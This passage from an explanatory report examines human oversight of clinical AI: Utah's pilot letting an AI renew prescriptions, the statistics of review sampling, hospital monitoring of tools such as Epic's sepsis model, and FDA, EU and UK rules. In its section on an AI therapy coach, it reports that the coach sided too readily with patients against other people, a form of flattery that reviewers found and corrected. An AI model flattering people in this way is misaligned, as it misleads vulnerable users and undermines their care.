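| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
| A | Obtain the patient's record from another provider, or have the patient agree to a free video appointment, before the AI could renew anything |
| B | Recommend that the patient share the record or book a free appointment, and write down the reason if she declines |
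| C | Nothing new |

The state recommended option B. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also compared the AI with existing practice, in which telehealth doctors often renew drugs without seeing earlier records, and pharmacists in Utah can give an emergency refill of a drug already on file without contacting the prescriber.

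The memorandum admits that these comparisons are only partly reassuring. A pharmacist may know the patient and can see whether she looks ill, while the AI has only a text conversation. Emergency refills are also a stopgap, whereas Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions, where changes in test results matter most.

Two of the state's reasons for choosing option B are weaker still. One is that a doctor reviews every renewal, but in phase two this will no longer happen before the prescription goes out. The other is that the list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most. But Nonalgorithmic names two drugs on the list that need blood tests for safe use, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure.

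The memorandum itself proposes extra conditions for several other drugs. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would also need recent laboratory results on file, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and a review twice a year from then on. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The AI could not renew short, tapering courses of steroids by itself, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list.

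According to the state's slides to the medical board, one drug is no longer on the list, and the requirements for records and continuing care are now stricter. Setting conditions for each drug seems better than applying option A or B to every drug. A patient could still renew an allergy tablet without finding her old records, while the AI would need a test result before renewing a drug that can damage her kidneys.

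### How long a sample takes to find an error

Phase three is the first in which most renewals would never reach a reviewing doctor. Suppose the AI renews 100 prescriptions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. It makes an error every ten days on average, and a 10% random sample has a one in ten chance of including it. So:

average wait for the first sampled error = 1 / (100 × 0.001 × 0.1) = 100 days

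By then the AI will have made about ten errors, of which doctors will have seen one. There is a 5% chance that no error appears in the sample for about 300 days. The agreement also allows a 5% sample, which makes the average wait 200 days. Reviewing the sample once a month adds to the delay.

If the error rate suddenly rises to one in 100, the average wait for a sampled error falls to ten days, but the AI will again have made about ten errors by then. A 10% sample therefore catches a sudden deterioration fairly quickly but does little for the individual patients affected. If the reviewer misses some of the sampled errors, noticing the deterioration will take longer.

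Reviewing a fixed percentage of renewals works especially badly in a small programme. Utah's completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most about 67 a month, so a 5–10% sample would contain three to seven. If one renewal in 1,000 contained an error, doctors reviewing a 10% sample would take more than 12 years on average to find the first one. At three minutes each, reviewing all 67 would take less than three and a half hours a month. At that volume, saving doctors' time is a weak reason for the state to accept sampling, though patients would get their medicines sooner if they didn't have to wait for approval.

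Doctors can also choose the sample by risk. If 100 of 1,000 renewals are for risky drugs and have an error rate of 1%, while the other 900 have an error rate of 0.1%, doctors who review 100 renewals at random would find an average of 0.19 errors. Reviewing the 100 risky renewals instead would find an average of one, about five times as many. Doctors would still need to review a small random sample of the others, because those drugs might have more errors than expected.

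Pharmacists and patients can report problems with renewals outside the sample, and Doctronic must track how often they ask for a doctor. They may notice a wrong dose or a new side effect but are unlikely to notice a slow loss of kidney function, so their reports can't replace the review of records.

### The pilots Utah added in October

Utah extended the approach to mental health before Doctronic finished phase one. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) describes an agreement with Legion Health that lets an AI renew prescriptions for a limited set of psychiatric drugs, with staged review.

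In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state's pilots now range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic and Legion, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined.

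The acne pilot goes further than renewals because the AI can issue a patient's first prescription. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) calls it the first state-regulated path of this kind and notes that doctors must still review every case. When Doctronic's AI renews a drug, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the treatment. An AI that starts treatment can get the diagnosis or the treatment wrong, so its reviewers need to check whether the patient has acne and whether the drug is safe for her.

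Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Mello's criticism that Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation of Doctronic after its launch. The state has since begun one, using ten volunteer clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic. Mello now sits on the state's advisory group for AI in health care. Evaluators will be most useful if they can choose which cases to examine and see the patients' full records, since a company's summary may leave out the same facts that its AI missed.

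Utah's slides to the medical board mention about 40 further proposals and several ways to regulate such systems permanently. One of the regulatory options is modelled on the training of doctors, with an FDA evaluation followed by a "digital residency" under state supervision. Human residents also earn independence in stages, but a supervisor who has seen a resident treat one condition can reasonably infer something about how she will treat another. That inference is much less safe with AI, so a system that has done well with blood pressure tablets should start again under prior approval when it moves on to antidepressants.

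## How hospitals monitor a system in use and switch it off

A system that passes every stage of a release can still get worse afterwards, and overriding its errors one at a time does not repair it. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight doesn't arise by itself, so a hospital has to assign people to it and train them. A hospital that does this thoroughly goes through a cycle:

1. It lists every AI tool it runs, with the version and a named owner.
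2. It tests each tool on its own patients before anyone acts on the output.
3. It decides in advance how badly a tool may perform before someone must step in.
4. It keeps measuring while the tool is in use, and collects incident reports from staff.
5. It investigates when a measurement crosses a limit or a patient comes to harm.
6. It changes the tool, restricts it or switches it off.

### Knowing what is running

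Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. Hospitals that named any uses had an average of about nine from a list of 16, which ranged from interpreting images to writing discharge summaries. A hospital needs to know which wards use each tool so that it can withdraw a faulty one from all of them, and it needs a record of versions so that it can trace an error to an update.

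Utah's draft law would make such an inventory compulsory. According to Nonalgorithmic, a hospital would have to answer six questions in writing about each AI tool:

- Which version is running?
- Which of the state's three classes does it belong to?
- Which patients does the hospital use it on?
- Who may act on its output, and when must a clinician review or overrule it?
- Who hears about it when the tool fails?
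- Who answers if a patient's lawyer writes?

The state would enforce this through the hospital's licence. The hospital also couldn't make using a tool a condition of employment, which would help a doctor who distrusts it. But none of the six questions is about how often the tool is wrong or how staff would manage without it, so a hospital could answer them all correctly even if the tool no longer worked.

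### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the software analyses real patients as they arrive, but the hospital hides the output from the clinicians treating them. Staff later compare the output with the diagnoses. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends such trials to check whether software is compatible with local systems, whether its probabilities are accurate and how it handles failures. A hospital might find that images from one scanner never reach the software, or that the vendor's threshold would produce 60 alarms a day.

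A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the output, because nobody acts on it. The hospital also needs to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output flags a bleed that the radiologist missed.

Regulatory clearance is a poor substitute for local testing. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025, and found that researchers had evaluated only three of them on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

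### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' electronic record software includes a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. More than half of US hospitals used the model, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis during their stay. Staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case.

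Results at other hospitals varied widely. Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites earlier tests of Epic's model that ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, and TechTarget reports a pooled figure of 0.65 from a later meta-analysis. Malcom adds that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do at any one hospital.

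The timing of the alerts was another problem. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Their results look very different depending on how soon after an alert the sepsis had to occur:

| | Sepsis at any time in the visit | Sepsis within six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were true | 31% | 7.6% |
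| Share of sepsis cases with an alert | 41% | 14.7% |

The median alert gave no advance warning. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a related problem in a study of 77,000 patients. The model appeared accurate when researchers counted predictions made after a patient had received tests or treatment for sepsis. A blood culture order is good evidence of sepsis, but the doctor who placed it already suspects the disease and gains little from an alert.

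Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used fixed weights, while the second learns from local data and uses a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, covers 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This is a large improvement, and the 2021 results no longer describe the current product fairly. But the second version still produced many alerts, only a small share of which were correct, and its performance varied between hospitals. The study recommends that each hospital test the model itself and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

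### Deciding how bad is too bad

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals specify before launch which failures would be unacceptable and when staff should not use the system. For example, one result attached to the wrong patient might be enough to stop a tool immediately.

Limits on error rates are harder to choose, because the number of errors varies by chance. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 heads a month, 45 of them show a bleed, and the software normally finds 90% of bleeds. It will miss four or five in a typical month. If the hospital investigates whenever the software misses eight or more bleeds in a month, it will investigate about once a year even when the software's performance hasn't changed. If the software's sensitivity falls to 80%, the hospital has about a 70% chance of noticing in the first month. Lowering the limit to six missed bleeds raises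 that chance to 91%, but the hospital would then investigate in 29% of months when sensitivity is still 90%.

Hospitals have little published guidance on how to choose measures for monitoring clinical AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources and found one guideline, with limited advice on which measures to use. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) still lists the question of which measures should trigger action as a research priority.

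### Drift

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, equipment, practice, coding systems and data from other systems as causes of drift. For example, if a laboratory switched from reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, a normal result would change from about 1 to about 88. A model built for the old units would then classify every patient as having kidney failure.

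Staff would notice a sudden failure within hours, but gradual changes in performance are harder to detect. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes software for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUROC averaged about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but varied between 0.66 and 0.74. Some of that variation may have been due to chance.

A hospital-wide average can hide a serious fault. If software finds 90% of bleeds on most scanners but only 60% on a new one that scans a tenth of the patients, its overall sensitivity falls only to 87%. The hospital needs separate figures for each scanner, site and major patient group, even though some groups will be too small for reliable estimates.

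Hospitals can track some measures daily, while others take much longer. Each has its own blind spot:

| Measure | When the hospital has it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with no output | Same day | Outputs that arrive but are wrong |
| Share of cases that raise an alarm | Same day | A fall in true alarms that a rise in false ones offsets |
| Share of alarms that clinicians override | Within days | Wrong outputs that clinicians accept |
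| Share of outputs that later prove wrong | Weeks to years | Patients who go elsewhere, and illness that treatment prevented |

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also recommends tracking staff training and any use of the system outside its approved purpose. It recommends that the supplier and hospital divide the monitoring work when they negotiate the contract. The hospital sees the patients, but perhaps only the supplier can see how the same version performs elsewhere.

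### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Outcomes can arrive too late to be useful. A woman whose mammogram the AI wrongly cleared may not be diagnosed for two years, and by then the hospital may have changed the software several times. The hospital never learns of other outcomes, for instance because the patient sought care elsewhere.

Software that predicts preventable illness can appear less accurate when doctors act on its alerts and prevent the illness. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and misses ten others who develop sepsis. Its true positive predictive value is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%. If doctors prevent sepsis in 20 of the 40, the records will show 20 true alerts and 80 false ones, and the software will appear to have a positive predictive value of 20% and a sensitivity of 67%.

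The software looks less accurate as doctors get better at preventing sepsis after a warning. If a hospital raised the alarm threshold as a result, it would lose some of the warnings that had worked. Retraining the model on these records could be even worse, because the model would learn that patients like these rarely develop sepsis.

An alert can also affect the records used to judge its accuracy. Ostermayer and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if organ function worsened and a doctor had ordered both a blood culture and an antibiotic. This definition is reasonable, but if an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the false alarm will be counted as correct.

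A silent trial avoids both problems because nobody acts on the alerts, but its results go out of date as patients and practice change. Experts can also review the records of patients who received early treatment and stayed well, though they often cannot tell who would have become ill without it. The clearest evidence comes from withholding alerts for some patients at random. This is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives, but easier when a hospital is unsure whether a tool helps.

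### From an incident report to a repair

Staff often notice faults that no routine measurement covers. Their reports are much more useful if the hospital has saved the input, the output, the software version and what appeared on the screen. When an infant died after Penda Health's software produced several red alerts, it was unclear whether the clinician had seen them.

An investigator can follow the case from the data to the patient. If the data were wrong, retraining the model won't help. If the data were right, running the same case through the previous version can show whether an update caused the error. If the output was right but appeared too late, or the clinician dismissed it, the hospital may need to change the display or the workload.

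The hospital can then switch the software off only where it fails, for example on one scanner, and leave it on for the others. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that every update have set tests, documented approval and a way to return to the previous version. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how staff at one NHS trust turned the problems they met while installing fracture-detection software into a checklist for later projects.

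Repairing the software protects only future patients. If it cleared 300 people while it was faulty, someone has to review their cases. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, proposes a framework that covers communicating with patients and giving them a way to seek redress, as well as monitoring and investigation. Regulators may also require a report.

### What a working off switch needs

A hospital that has the right to stop a tool may still be unable to do so at night. It needs someone on each shift with the authority to stop the tool without waiting for a committee, and a way to switch it off without shutting down the image archive or the patient record system.

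Staff also need to know at once when the tool is switched off. A disabled bleed detector looks the same as one that has found nothing, so a radiologist may be reassured when no flag appears. Someone must also deal with work in progress, such as orders that the software has placed but the pharmacy has not yet filled.

The hardest requirement is a fallback that staff can still carry out. A screening programme that had cut its staff to match the AI strategy in the Spanish mammography trial would leave its radiologists with 2.75 times as many readings on the day it switched the software off. It could delay some appointments or arrange in advance to borrow radiologists, but keeping some spare capacity would be safer. Regular sessions with the software off would show whether staff can still do the work and how long it takes.

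Switching off a deteriorating tool is not always the safest choice. A second-opinion tool that catches fewer mistakes than it used to may still be better than none, provided its users know about the decline. A tool that clears patients by itself is more dangerous when it deteriorates, but instead of stopping it, the hospital may be able to go back to having staff approve its decisions before they take effect.

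Utah's draft could also make hospitals wary of being able to switch a system off. It would extend malpractice liability to anyone with the practical ability to disable a system that acts before a clinician's review.

### Overseeing 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, also offers an AI coach between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over ten months, or about 1,160 a day. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 58 hours of clinicians' time a day.

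The coach helps patients reflect and practise skills. Its instructions forbid it to diagnose, recommend medicines or handle a crisis. Before releasing a new version, the company tests it in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals taking extra doses of a prescribed drug.

During real conversations, a separate LLM checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or domestic violence. If the concern is mild, the coach asks whether the patient is safe and suggests sources of help. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the patient's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off for one client or all of them.

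Another LLM later scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and social workers then review a subset. They prioritize safety alerts, sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and include a random sample of conversations that raised no concern.

In these reviews, clinicians found that the software was unnecessarily directing patients with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, so the company adjusted the threshold. They also found that the coach sided too readily with patients in their quarrels with other people. This was partly because the model was given so much of the earlier conversation that it drifted towards the patient's point of view, so the company gave it less. Scult and colleagues report that both changes worked, but give no figures.

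Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations that the scoring LLM had flagged as in those it had not. The flags therefore help reviewers decide where to look, but the LLM could still miss most of the poor conversations, so the random sample is essential. If the LLM flags 10% of conversations, a fourfold difference means that it catches only 31% of the poor ones. It would have to flag 20% to catch half.

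Scult and colleagues do not report how many conversations clinicians reviewed, how often the software paused one, or how many crises it missed. The number of missed crises matters most and is the hardest to obtain, because a patient in danger may stop typing. They report that patients used more positive language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but an LLM made that judgement, and the result is weak evidence of better health. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, and the other two advise or collaborate with it.

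The paper argues that reviewing every output fails at scale and may reduce safety, because people are bad at watching for rare errors. The company's experience shows that the alternative is workable, but there was no comparison group to show whether it is safer.

### How many hospitals monitor their tools

The best figures come from a national survey by the American Hospital Association. It asked what proportion of their predictive AI hospitals had evaluated using their own data, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives the shares of AI-using hospitals that had done so for all or most of their models:

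| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Tested for bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Monitored after launch | Not asked | 58.1% |

About 79% of hospitals monitored at least some of their models in 2024, but *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. Both could be true, since a hospital can truthfully report that it monitors a model even if someone only looks briefly at a chart once a year. In a 2025 survey of finance leaders, 70% of health systems had some process for governing AI, but only 18% called theirs mature, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*.

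The hospital survey's monitoring figures also cover only predictive AI. The share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, mostly for software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests an inexpensive check for such software, in which clinicians write their own short version of one note in 20 before reading the AI's draft. This would reveal omissions they might miss in a fluent draft.

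*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), published in November, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none described a formal arrangement for continuing oversight by clinicians. Yesil does not name the review, so it is hard to check how the studies were chosen or what counted as a formal arrangement.

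Yesil's review is better evidence of what researchers publish than of what hospitals do, so it doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight disappears once software goes live. Researchers often write up a deployment soon after launch and concentrate on accuracy, so they may not mention a hospital's monitoring committee. The review also covers only twelve studies, and even if these are typical, as many as a fifth of all such studies could describe continuing oversight. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks called for maintenance and monitoring, so hospitals have plenty of advice to monitor their tools but few published examples of how to do it. Only the records of the organisations that deployed the tools could show whether anyone was monitoring them.

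## What regulators can require, change and withdraw

A regulator can change a tool in every hospital at once, but knows little about how any one hospital uses it. Most of its information comes from the maker's application and later reports of harm. The FDA's main powers over AI devices are below, in the order they apply to a product. None of them apply to software that qualifies for the decision-support exemption.

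| Power | What the FDA sees | How quickly it works |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sale | The maker's tests, design documents and proposed instructions | The target is 90 days for most devices and 150 for new types, not counting time spent waiting for the maker |
| Conditions of use | The proposed instructions, then any complaints of misuse | Conditions apply from the first sale |
| Advance approval of changes | The maker's plan, but usually not each new version | Updates within the plan need no further review |
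| Incident reports | The maker's account of a death, serious injury or malfunction | The maker has 30 days to report, or five working days if urgent action is needed |
| Voluntary correction or recall | The reason and the products affected | The maker reports within ten working days of starting |
| Ordered recall | Evidence that serious harm or death is reasonably likely | The FDA can halt distribution first, then order a recall after offering a hearing |
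| Withdrawal of authorisation | Evidence that the device is unsafe or ineffective, or that the application was wrong | Slowly, because the maker can contest it |

### Evidence and conditions before sale

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker of a new bleed detector, for example, can compare it with an older one. IDx-DR had no predecessor in 2018, so the FDA used its De Novo route, which creates a new category of device with its own requirements. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

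In the European Union, the reviewer is usually a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has authorised to certify devices. The maker pays for the review.

Either kind of reviewer sees a product's accuracy on cases the maker collected, and disease may be far more common in those cases than among a hospital's patients. Showing that a new product is equivalent to an older one also provides no evidence of its effect on patients if nobody tested the older one's effect.

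The authorisation also fixes who may use the product, on which patients and for what purpose. These conditions bind the maker much more tightly than the doctor, because the FDA regulates products and leaves medical practice to the states. In April 2022 the FDA sent health care providers a letter reminding them of the conditions on software that flags possible blocked arteries in the brain, though the letter could not make them comply. The FDA was concerned that some providers might be using the flags to diagnose strokes. The software was only meant to reorder the queue of scans to be read, and it might not check every artery where a blockage can occur.

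### Approving changes before the maker writes them

A maker normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement discourages makers from retraining a model that has started to fail. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a set of future changes along with the product. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

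The maker of a bleed detector might plan to retrain it on scans from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many bleeds as the old one, with no more false alarms, on a separate set of scans. Only a version that passes can go straight to hospitals. A version that clears scans without a radiologist would be a different product and need its own review.

The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress gave it explicit authority, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't trigger a new one.

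These plans depend heavily on the test that a retrained version must pass. If a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a maker that tries 20 such versions has a 64% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. The plan therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or require fresh test cases, and inspectors need to see the failed versions as well as the one that passed.

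When a product is built on another company's LLM, that company may change the model without telling the device maker. The consultancy Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a standard test every night, which would reveal a change within a day. A contract that fixes the model version would prevent such changes.

### Incidents, corrections and recalls

Incident reporting works best when a device obviously breaks. A bleed detector with a published sensitivity of 90% may be working as its maker described when it misses a bleed. If the radiologist misses the bleed too, the hospital may record a human error and never mention the software.

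Reports also don't show how often the software was used. Twenty reports of missed bleeds would be far more worrying if the software had read 2,000 scans than if it had read two million. The FDA can ask the maker how many scans the software has read, but it can't tell how many missed bleeds went unreported. US hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, but doctors' offices don't have to, and these include many of the family practices where retinal software makes diagnoses by itself.

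In the EU, a manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 if someone has died or unexpectedly become seriously ill, and within 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. National authorities can then require a correction, restrict the product or take it off the market.

A software "recall" often means an update or new instructions, and the product stays in use. The Zio AT heart monitor, from the US company iRhythm, is a patch that sends recordings of a patient's heartbeat for analysis with the help of an AI algorithm. It could send only a limited number of recordings while the patient wore it, and then it stopped transmitting. In September 2022 iRhythm notified customers that it was correcting the labelling to explain this limit. The FDA criticised the company's handling of the problem, among other things, in a warning letter in May 2023.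 Testing the algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed the fault, because the algorithm never received the missing recordings.

Eight months passed between the notice and the warning letter. The FDA can act much faster when it has evidence that a device will probably kill or seriously injure people, but a gradual fall in accuracy rarely provides that evidence. A hospital that tracks its own results could notice the fall and switch the software off long before the FDA had enough evidence to act.

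### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which covers most diagnostic software.

The first requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The second sets the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both.

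The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example with a bleed detector |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it confuses calcium with blood, and notice when a scanner's images stop arriving |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Read an unflagged scan as carefully as a flagged one |
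| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 0.09 does not mean a 9% chance of a bleed |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Report a scan as clear despite a flag |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Turn off the flags without shutting down the image archive |

The fifth paragraph requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications and has no bearing on medical devices.

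A separate article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system but sets no standard for how well they do it. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment were able to interpret and reject the suggestions, yet they corrected fewer than half of the wrong ones. A maker could satisfy clause (b) by warning users about automation bias, but physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice. The Act would be more demanding if notified bodies asked makers to measure how often reviewers using the actual product catch wrong recommendations and how often they wrongly change correct ones.

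The article doesn't require a person to approve each output either, so an autonomous tool can comply. Clause (d) is harder for such tools to satisfy, because if software clears a mammogram that no radiologist reads, nobody can reverse that result on the day. The maker would have to argue that random checks and the power to stop the system are proportionate to the risk.

Device law already requires makers to reduce risks through safe design first, then protective measures, and only then warnings and training. Article 14 of the AI Act fits this order because it treats human oversight as a way to deal with the remaining risks. The maker can use one set of technical documents for both laws, and the same notified body checks them. Device law also covers most incident reporting. The AI Act adds a specific duty to show how a person can understand, override and stop the product.

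That duty does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply from 2 August 2027, but amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, the date is now 2 December 2027. Systems already on sale will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so for years hospitals could be using older products that are not subject to Article 14.

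The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a different part of the Act. The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission would have to add any equivalent requirements to device law.

### The UK's position

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates clinical AI as a medical device, mostly under regulations from 2002. Those rules put some software in the lowest risk class, where the maker certifies its own product. Since June 2025, makers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents, with deadlines like the EU's.

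Great Britain still accepts many devices with EU certification. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is not British law, but it could still influence products in British hospitals because manufacturers are unlikely to remove an off switch for one market. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules.

The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, which tests how existing rules apply to new AI products. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in health care, chaired by Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. For now, some of the most specific limits come from the health service as a buyer. For example, NHS England's advice to keep the second read for patients with black or brown skin is more specific about human review of DERM than UK device law is.

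### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. It is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

The FDA's discussion paper rates each function of a product on two scales. The first rises from giving information to directing someone to act, then to acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally to acting alone. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk. A product that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat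 infection ranks below one that starts stroke treatment on its own. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive.

This is closer to Utah's classes than the FDA's exemption criteria are, because it covers what happens after the output. It also accounts for the fact that patients usually can't check medical advice, so a product for patients may fall into a higher risk category than one for doctors.

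The FDA would test an LLM product somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies test doctors. Benchmarks would cover ten abilities, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. The maker would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways, which range from running the product on past cases to a prospective study. The FDA would test the finished product, since the same LLM can behave very differently when its instructions and safeguards change.

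Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out a gap in this plan. A maker has to define acceptable performance before testing for it, and the paper does not explain how to do that for a product whose answers vary. A bleed is either present or absent, but two good doctors might write different treatment plans. The FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. The second standard is easier to meet and could let through a product that repeats an average doctor's mistakes with many more patients.

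It is unclear how many regulated products use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported that none was on the market, while Innolitics says the FDA cleared one from UpDoc in December 2025. Both may be right, because a cleared product is not necessarily on sale. UpDoc's product also may not count as generative AI, since it uses an LLM for conversation but is built on a fixed protocol.

### How doctors, hospitals and companies responded

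The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The AMA, the largest US association of doctors, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. Few commenters would disagree with those aims, but deciding who should do the work is harder. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

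Makers know the most about the model, but they can't see whether a hospital has cut its review time or connected the wrong scanner. For makers to monitor their products, hospitals will have to send them data, and someone will have to pay for collecting it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but complains that companies could not tell where their products belong. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp boundaries would lead makers to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. It also opposes treating products for patients as riskier by default. The request for examples is reasonable, but some sharp boundaries are unavoidable because the FDA must eventually decide whether a particular product needs a clinical study.

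### Disclosure and payment

While the FDA was considering new requirements for makers, another part of the US government removed some existing ones. Certified electronic record systems have had to show users how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Nonalgorithmic reports that a final rule of 28 October 2026 ends that requirement on 28 December. The rule also removes a risk management requirement.

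A hospital considering a sepsis model will still be able to ask for this information, but a small hospital may have little power to insist on it. Even with disclosure, hospitals needed to test models locally, as the varied results of Epic's first sepsis model showed. But a hospital could at least learn from disclosure that a model had been built on patients unlike its own before spending months on a trial. Utah's draft would instead require hospitals to obtain such information before they use a tool.

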